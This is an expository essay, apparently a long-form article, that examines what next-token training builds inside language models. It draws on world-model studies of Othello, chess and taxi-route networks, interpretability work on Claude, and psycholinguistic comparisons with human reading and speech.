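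Piper thinks descriptions like Harper's are misleading because they leave out the later training, which she credits with almost all the intelligent behaviour of current systems. One of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader argued that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information comes from the base model.

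Part of this disagreement is over the word "predictor", and on this point Piper has the better case. A prediction is normally about something that exists or will happen independently, such as the next word of a page that someone has written. When a model trained by reinforcement learning answers a new question, there is no such page. The reader is right that the output is still always a set of probabilities for the next token, but calling it a prediction means little more than that the model writes one token at a time.

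But she probably overstates how much the later training contributes. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. If all ten answers to the mathematics problem had been wrong, the training would have had no correct answer to make more probable. The base model has to supply the language, most of the facts and at least an occasional correct answer.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander replies that the critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person working on a sum is not thinking about either. Likewise, training selects weights that predict well, but those weights may carry out any computation that helps. This argument applies even to base models. Alexander adds that the brain, too, may learn largely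 by predicting its next sensory input.

The comparison shows that training a system to predict words doesn't necessarily limit it to statistics about words. Language models may still contain nothing more, because selection for a goal can also produce something crude. An n-gram model, for example, has the same objective as a transformer but consists only of statistics about words.

### What accurate prediction requires

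Some people argue that predicting text very well requires a model of whatever produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. They argue that to predict the answer accurately, a system must be able to work out what the professor would think, and so must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses another of their examples, in which doctors record the course of a disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to write down that the patient developed a fever, while a system has the harder task of predicting the fever from the earlier notes. The blog argues that to keep improving, the system would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

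With unlimited storage, even perfect prediction would not require reasoning, because a dictionary like the one Shannon imagined for chess could list the right probabilities after every possible text. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, and the short matches that Liu and colleagues found show how quickly real text goes beyond anything in a collection. A network of limited size that predicts new text well must therefore have found regularities that carry over from one text to another.

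Those regularities need not be the ones that produced the text. A model could learn that mentions of bats and coughs in case notes tend to come before mentions of a fever, and predict the fever correctly, without representing any cause. This gap would show only when someone asked about an untried treatment. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the loss is enough to make a model's text statistically indistinguishable from its training text, even over long stretches. This result is about the output, and two models could produce the same output by different means.

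Real models also don't reach the minimum loss, and a model with a low average loss can still have large gaps in its abilities. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 tokens and only ten of them depend on physics. Two models each have an average loss of 2 on the other 990. One can do the physics and gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 50%, while the other can't and gives each 1%. Their average losses over the whole transcript are 1.99 and 2.03, a difference of only about 2%, even though only the first model could answer the student.

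*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes transformers that predicted text without fully recovering its source. They saw examples from an unfamiliar artificial language and had to continue them. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, their probabilities differed on average by 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model based on the same examples, and by 0.36 from the language's true probabilities. Some of the second gap is unavoidable with few examples, but the transformers seem to have relied heavily on counts of short sequences.

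The small difference in the physics transcript still matters during training. The ignorant model has a loss of 4.61 instead of 0.69 on each of the ten tokens, and training adjusts its weights to reduce that loss. Once a model has learned the spelling, grammar and common phrases that make most tokens easy to predict, more of the remaining improvement has to come from tokens like these. Next-token training therefore rewards understanding of physics, though indirectly and in small amounts, and it equally rewards any shortcut that predicts the same tokens.

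## What next-token training builds inside the network

A low average loss does not show how a network makes its predictions, so researchers have to look inside it. This is easiest with a small network trained only on records of a game. The rules and the board position determine which moves are legal, so researchers know exactly what produced the text and can check whether anything inside the network corresponds to the board.

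### A board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a disc's colour may depend on moves from throughout the game.

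Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player placed a disc. The network was given no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because another copy had an error rate of only 0.02% after training without any games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games.

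They then trained probes, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, to read from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves by itself, but the same kind of probe got about 26% of the squares wrong on a network with random weights, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

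Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose one internal number is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight can turn this number into "black". Linear probes worked well once they were trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

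To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal numbers partway through a forward pass until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the change in every later layer, since those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. They did not change the list of moves in the input. If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the legal moves for the edited position, which did not occur in the game.

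The researchers tried this in 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A stored list of positions could not produce this second result, because the training games contained no such positions.

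The main finding holds across several types of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

Random legal games are close to an ideal case, though, because the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, and nothing else helps predict the next move. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on a much smaller set of championship games, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong.

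### A chess model that estimates the players' strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network could learn a board from human games, given enough of them. The network had 50 million weights and trained on 16 million chess games from Lichess. It read each game in ordinary notation, where "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3, and predicted the text one character at a time. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen rated at roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, each had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

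Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then edited the network's internal board in 5,000 positions. In each, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece on that square from the internal numbers, leaving the piece in the written record of the game. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the network kept moving it. The edit raised this to 92.0%, but it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

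*LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) proposes that a language model playing chess only completes a sequence of moves and need not represent the pieces. "Nf3", for example, does not specify which physical knight is moving. Karvonen's edits are strong evidence against this for his network, because changing the internal board changed the predictions even though the sequence of moves stayed the same. The edits do not establish whether general language models represent the pieces, since chess is only a small part of their training text.

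The network also learned about the players' skill. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. This information improves predictions because a weak player is more likely to overlook a threat.

Karvonen averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for weak players, and took the difference. In games from the normal starting position, adding this difference to them hardly changed the network's results, but subtracting it cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The training objective rewards this. A network that predicts people's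 moves can therefore have more chess ability than its games show.

### Accurate predictions and unreliable maps

A network can nearly always predict legal moves without learning much about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because a column is hardly ever full.

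They proposed two tests that look further ahead than the next move. The first is that the network should accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same position. The second is that when two sequences lead to different positions, it should accept some continuation after one and reject it after the other. That continuation may have to be long. In the giant Connect 4 game, two positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up in one of them.

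Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers read a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, and predicted the next turn. Their turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the transformers' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Forced detours also made the transformers much worse at reaching the destination.

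Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were very far from having recovered the map. However, a person with a perfect map can also take a wrong turn after losing track of where they are. The researchers found signs that the transformers' internal numbers encoded the taxi's current location, but their new tests used only outputs, which cannot easily distinguish a faulty map from losing track of the location.

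Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked more closely inside one of the same transformers, which had trained on random walks through the city instead of shortest routes. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 test cases, they also edited the location by replacing the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the patterns of random intersections. A separate component represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

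This network did have a good map, and its errors came mainly from losing track of its current location. It has only 1,600 numbers at each layer for more than 4,500 intersections, so it stores each intersection as a pattern across shared numbers, and the patterns overlap. If the pattern for the true location becomes weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network may output a street that does not exist at the true location. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal next turn, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns.

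The tests made such errors more likely. Training rides began nine moves from the destination, while the start and end points in one test were typically 32 moves apart. When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the true location, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for accepting the same continuations after equivalent routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1.

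Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes or slightly varied ones. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In a harsh test with forced detours, they reached the destination on 0.0% and 0.2% of rides, compared with 63.1% for the network trained on random walks. One of the two was as large as the random-walk network, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Training on shortest routes probably teaches a network less about where unusual turns lead.

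A network may track positions well without learning the law that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The forces it produced did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. This illustrates the gap between prediction and explanation, but it is weaker evidence about the original network than an edit would be, because the extra training changed the network.

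### Rhymes and sums in a large language model

Large language models have no single board or map to look for. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret. One might be active for words that rhyme with "it", and another for numbers near 60. For a given input, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

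*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that Claude considered possible rhymes before writing the second line, rather than only when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", although this does not rhyme.

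The edits also changed the words in the middle of the line, which had to lead up to the new ending. So Claude's choice of one token can depend on a word it will write several tokens later. The program still adds one token at a time and keeps no separate plan between steps. Later forward passes can use information about "rabbit" because they also process the line break, where that information first appeared.

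Next-token training does not always produce this kind of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied stricter criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, and found that it completed the same kind of couplet without choosing the rhyme in advance. On short programming tasks, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude added 36 and 59. Two sets of features worked in parallel:

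- One set dealt with approximate size. From a number near 36 and a number near 60, it produced a sum somewhere near 92.
- The other set dealt with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the correct answer. The last-digit features worked like a memorised addition table, and Claude also used them in texts that did not mention addition, for example to work out the year a journal volume was published.

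When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced computation contained no carrying step. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to produce the answers separately. Next-token training rewards both skills, but does not reward making the explanation match the computation.

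The second network only approximates Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. The edits are good evidence that particular features matter, but each edit applies to a particular input, and the published examples come from cases where the method worked.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition and other arithmetic in several openly available models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They found that a small share of the units accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance. Each of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics"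 because the rules of thumb work together in no particular order.

Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one unit raises the scores of all answers from 90 to 99, another raises those of all answers ending in 5, and a third raises those of all odd answers. All three raise the score of 95, but only two raise the score of 93 or of 85. The correct answer gets the highest total even though none of the units has added the two numbers. Deep Blue's evaluation function also added the values of thousands of features, but people chose those features, whereas training produced the ones in Llama.

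### How simple and how human-like the mechanisms are

Each part of these mechanisms is simple in that it does very little computation, but a bag of heuristics as a whole is not simple, because describing it fully means listing a great many rules. The school method has a much shorter description and works for numbers of any length, whereas rules tied to particular ranges will probably fail on numbers much larger than those in the training text.

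Claude adds more like a person who estimates the size of the answer and checks the last digit than like one using the school method, but a person would normally notice doing this and could report it. Choosing the rhyme first is closer to human practice, since many people who write verse pick a rhyme word and then write towards it. The internal boards also roughly resemble what people do when they play chess blindfold, keeping track of the position from a list of moves. None of these experiments tested whether details such as the time each step takes or the most common errors match people's.

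The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's network is similar. It represents future moves, as a chess player's calculation does, but through specialised components in a single forward pass. So some mechanisms in these networks have a human-like overall plan and others do not, and few can be described both briefly and completely.

### General language models at chess

The small chess models were trained only on games. A general language model is trained on text about many subjects, including a good deal about chess. Chess can test how far the model can go beyond that text, because most possible positions have never occurred anywhere, though a few opening positions appear in thousands of games and books.

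Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, they made ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept positions that were not in the database. For the third, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They gave each position to a language model as a line of text and asked for the best move.

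The table shows how often the answer was not a legal move. "Reasoning" means the model first wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps. The GPT figures are for moves given by their start and target squares, and the others are for moves in ordinary chess notation.

| Model | Tested | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
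| GPT-4o | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | March 2026 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | March 2026 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so a model that applied them reliably should not make more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard the increase in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns.

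But the side to move was also in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. Positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves on the random boards. Without a check, the increase was smaller but did not disappear. GPT-4o's rate in ordinary notation, for example, rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with random placement. Claude's 72.0% also includes many answers cut off by the researchers' length limit. Without those, its rate was 54.3%.

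The moves also got worse. The researchers used Stockfish to measure the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 12 per move in familiar positions and 299 in random ones. With minimal reasoning, even its legal moves in random positions were no better than random legal moves.

The models chose worse moves on scrambled boards, but a chess master probably would too. The master in Chase and Simon's experiment lost his advantage in remembering positions when they scrambled the pieces. The models' illegal moves are stronger evidence that they differ from people. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when detecting checks, even in an unfamiliar notation that slowed them down. But detecting checks was much easier than choosing a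 move on a crowded board, and no people attempted the 1,500 positions in this study.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly helps models make better use of what they have memorised, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by about 23% in familiar positions but by only 4% in random ones. Yet illegal moves on the random boards also fell, from 65.0% to 12.4%, which is hard to explain by recall because the model had almost certainly never seen those positions. Almost all the remaining illegal moves occurred when the side to move was in check, and only 0.9% of moves were illegal otherwise. GPT-5 seems to apply most of the rules to new positions quite well when it writes out intermediate steps, but not when it has to answer almost immediately.

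These failures are compatible with what Karvonen found. His network was trained on little except chess and could track the board move by move, while the general models had to reconstruct an unfamiliar position from a compressed line of text. The study did not test other ways of presenting the position, so some of the illegal moves may come from errors in reconstructing the board.

Newer models play complete games fairly well. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs of different strengths. On Lichess's rating scale, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 2071, both with a high reasoning setting. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 1822. These ratings are rough because each model played so few games, and the games used only two openings, both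 very common.

### Queen, with and without a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues also built Queen, a language model of about 4 billion weights that plays chess and explains its moves. It combines a small general language model with Leela's chess network, used without its tree search. As the language model writes, extra layers between the two let it use the chess network's internal numbers. These numbers represent the board in a way the chess network has already learned, so the language model does not have to build its own representation from text.

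The language model first had to learn to read this representation. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connecting layers on questions that a program could answer exactly, such as which pieces stand on a certain file or would attack a square after a given series of moves. The model then learned from about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After this training, its rating was 1782.

Queen's rating rose to 2697 over seven further rounds of training, although it dropped by about 100 points in one of them. The median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2730. In each round, the model suggested three moves in a position and wrote an explanation of the position after each one. Another language model combined these explanations into a new one for the original position. If Stockfish rated the new line of play at least as high as the old one, the new explanation became training data. AlphaZero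 similarly learned from its own search, but used move probabilities instead of written explanations.

To find out how much the chess network contributed, the researchers trained a version that received the complete position as text instead, using the same practice questions and the same kind of explanations. Its rating was 514, compared with 1782 for the version with the chess network. Another model in the study that lost all 32 of its games was also rated 514, so this figure only marks the bottom of the scale. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that were not mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. It was only 1.3% for a version that had the chess network but skipped the practice questions. The language model therefore needed both the chess network's knowledge and training in how to read it.

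The researchers made this comparison before the seven rounds of improvement, so it does not show how strong the finished Queen would be without the chess network. It also does not show that all language models need such a network, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 without one. But GPT-5.6 Sol is probably hundreds of times larger and writes out long reasoning before each move, and one of its games could cost the researchers more than $15.

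The finished Queen chose better moves than the general models, but its explanations were not better:

| Model | Rating | First moves without a mistake, puzzles | Whole lines without a mistake, puzzles | Use of chess concepts in explanations, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
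| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

The last column partly measures whether an explanation uses terms such as "fork" and "pin" correctly and describes a move's consequences accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol gave these marks, so its own first place is weak evidence that its explanations are the best. But it also rated Gemini's explanations well above Queen's, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that errors about such concepts can persist from one training round to the next.

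Queen might take its move from Leela's network and then write reasons to fit. To check this, the researchers chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were about equally good. Queen and Leela's network agreed in only 46.2% of them, so Queen does not just copy the network's first choice. However, a small disturbance could also change the choice between nearly equal moves, so the disagreement does not show that the written reasons decided Queen's move. Because Queen writes its explanation before it names the move, researchers could test this more directly by changing a reason partway through the explanation and seeing whether Queen chooses a different move. Li and colleagues did something similar when they changed a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board.

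## How people produce language, and where models differ

According to *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations*, psychologists' models of how people turn what they want to say into speech differ in detail but share the same main steps. Speakers decide which concepts to refer to, select suitable words from memory and build up the form of those words.

### From message to sound

When someone wants to mention a gift, the concept activates an entry called a lemma, according to a model by Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer. The lemma holds the word's grammatical properties but not its sound. Related entries become active too, so "balloon" may compete with "gift", an example from *Beyond behavior*. After selecting "gift", the speaker retrieves its sounds, combines them into syllables and turns these into movements of the tongue and lips. To produce a whole sentence,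 the speaker must also decide what the subject and object are and put the words in order, which *Incremental Phonological Encoding during Unscripted Sentence Production* calls grammatical encoding.

Some of the evidence about how people produce language comes from slips of the tongue. These are rare, perhaps one in a thousand words, and *Modeling Interactions between Speech Production and Perception* notes that researchers typically have to provoke them in experiments. Someone who means "put the cake in the oven" may say "put the oven in the cake". The speaker must have had "oven" ready early, and it replaced another noun, not a verb. Sounds can also swap, as in "a tup of kea", but usually only between nearby words. Speakers therefore seem to choose words further ahead than they prepare sounds.

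People take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture of a familiar object. In *Exploring the Time Course of Lexical Access in Language Production*, Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) played a distracting word at different moments before or after the picture appeared, or just as it appeared. A word with a related meaning slowed naming only if it began 150 milliseconds before the picture, while a word with a similar sound helped only if it began with the picture or 150 milliseconds later. This is what we would expect if speakers select a word by its meaning and then retrieve its sound.

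Indefrey and Levelt (2004) combined many such experiments in *The Spatial and Temporal Signatures of Word Production Components*. They estimated that a speaker has the concept after about 175 milliseconds, the lemma after 250 and the word's sounds after 330. The speaker spends most of the remaining time forming syllables and preparing the movements of speech. These are averages for single words, and the steps may overlap.

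How far ahead people plan a sentence depends on what they are planning. Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon found in 1999 that people took longer to start a sentence like "The dog and the foot move above the kite" than one like "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". The objects are the same, so the difference suggests that speakers prepare the first phrase more fully than the rest. Pauses tend to come before words that are hard to predict, presumably because those words take longer to find. Speakers also pronounce a word differently depending on how predictable it is from the words after it, which makes sense if they have already planned some of what follows. *Back to the Future* (2025) examines this effect alongside that of predictability from the words before.

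Speakers also check their own speech, before and after they say it. *Mind what you say* (De Zubicaray, Hartsuiker and Acheson, 2014) describes a dispute about how this checking works. Most researchers had assumed that people monitor their own speech with the same system they use to understand others. Alternatives include a monitor specific to speech production and a more general system that also checks other actions.

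A language model has no built-in stage for deciding on a message. Training can produce something similar, as when Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line, but often the content isn't settled until the program draws a token. Asked to name a pleasant city, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Rome" 35%. The draw determines which city the rest of the answer will praise. A speaker may be just as undecided, but normally chooses the city first and then finds its name. The basic loop also has no separate monitor to catch errors, although a model can correct itself in later text.

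### People predict words too

Prediction plays a larger part in understanding language than in these accounts of speaking. Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten that people are predictors too, and experiments on reading give this some support. People read predictable words faster, and researchers use language models to measure how predictable each word is.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is also the training loss for that word. It is usually expressed in bits, so a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

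In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used eye-tracking records from 29 to 54 native speakers of each language, who read 12 short articles with the same content in every language. The researchers predicted how long readers would look at each word, with and without using its surprisal. Including surprisal improved the predictions in all 11 languages, among them Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Each extra bit of surprisal typically added only a few milliseconds to the time readers spent on a word.

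The way reading time varies with a word's probability is evidence about what readers are doing. If they prepare likely words in advance, the time saved should be proportional to the word's probability. Reading times should then hardly differ between words with probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, because readers would have prepared neither. If most of their effort goes into revising their interpretation as each word arrives, reading time should grow with surprisal, and the less likely word should take noticeably longer.

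Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) compared these possibilities in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets. Surprisal fitted reading times better than plain probability did, so halving a word's probability adds about the same reading time whether the word was likely or unlikely to begin with. This favours the idea that readers revise an interpretation, although other processes could produce the same curve.

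The result does not show that readers calculate probabilities as a transformer does. Surprisal from a table of word-sequence counts also predicted reading times, though less well than surprisal from GPT-2, and few people would conclude that readers consult such a table. Anything that tracks how often words follow one another will probably predict reading times to some extent.

### Better predictors, worse models of readers

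If readers and language models predicted words in the same way, a model that predicts text better should also predict reading times better. Early studies found this pattern, but later studies of larger models with more training found the reverse.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested how well 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights, predicted people's reading times. They used data from 181 people reading stories and ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model gave the best fit on both datasets. Shain and colleagues likewise found that the smallest GPT-2 did better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many weights.

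The larger models' surprisal was too low to account for the time readers spend on names, other nouns and adjectives. For example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability after "Elvis", but readers still take time over the name. Average surprisal on such words was typically more than 2 bits lower for the largest model than for the smallest, which means the largest model gave them at least four times the probability.

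*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens. Further training made them better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times. This reconciles the two sets of studies, because a model must learn a good deal of language before its predictions resemble a reader's, and the resemblance weakens if training continues too long.

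Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the difference partly to memory. A transformer has access to every word in its context, whereas people forget. When a passage repeats, large models predict the second copy with probabilities near one, but people predict it much less accurately.

People also have trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb. Models predict only mild difficulty, possibly because they can track several readings of the sentence at once. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its surprisal fit human data better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) is consistent with this finding.

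### Predicting brain recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences. For each model, they fitted a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the brain responses, then tested how well it predicted data left out of the fitting.

The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in some of the brain data. Explainable variation is only the part of the signal that the researchers estimated they could predict from other people's responses to the same sentences, and brain recordings contain a lot of noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better.

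Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Earlier studies had often used neighbouring parts of the same recording for fitting and testing. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the person is reading. With this split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the brain activity they had explained. Networks with random weights had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but sentence length and position were enough to account for that.

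These problems weaken the original result, but even a perfect fit would not show that the brain and the model use the same procedure. If some part of the brain responds to word length, any program that outputs word length will predict activity there, however the program computes it.

Language models may also reach similar probabilities in different ways. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) extracted next-word predictions after each layer of three small networks. After the first layer, all three already tended to give likely words higher probabilities than unlikely ones. But in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities changed sharply at the last layer. If networks trained on text can differ in this way, we can infer little about the intermediate steps from a match between a network's output and a person's reading times.

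### Words heard and words read

People learn to speak from far less language than large models are trained on. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A child hearing 11 million words a year, the upper limit given by Wilcox and colleagues, would take about 1.4 million years to hear that many.

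The comparison is not entirely fair. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and others respond to what they say. Llama 3 learned much that no 12-year-old knows, and a good part of its training text presumably taught it facts and specialised subjects rather than basic grammar.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. About 40% of the text is speech to children or writing for them. Oh and Linzen conclude from the results that models can learn robust generalisations about language from this much text. On the organisers' tests in the first competition, in 2023, the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But the winners learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, so their success is not direct evidence about next-token prediction.

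Models therefore seem able to learn much of grammar from about as much language as a person encounters, but not the range of abilities people expect from ChatGPT. A small training set also does not guarantee human-like learning. The models that best matched readers in Oh's study had seen about two billion tokens, roughly 20 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

### When the answer is improbable text

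A person who knows how to decode a cipher can apply the same steps to any message. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues suspected that language models would do worse when the correct answer was improbable text. They tested five models on 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. In one task, the model had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

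Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. To find the most probable answer given the coded message, a system should choose the answer that maximises

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first term is how well the answer fits the cipher, and the second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. With perfect decoding, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a network's estimate of the fit is imperfect. In one coded sentence, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose its estimate of the fit was six times as high for "chanted", but its estimate of the probability in that sentence was 20 times as high for "changed". The product of the two terms would then be more than three times as high for "changed".

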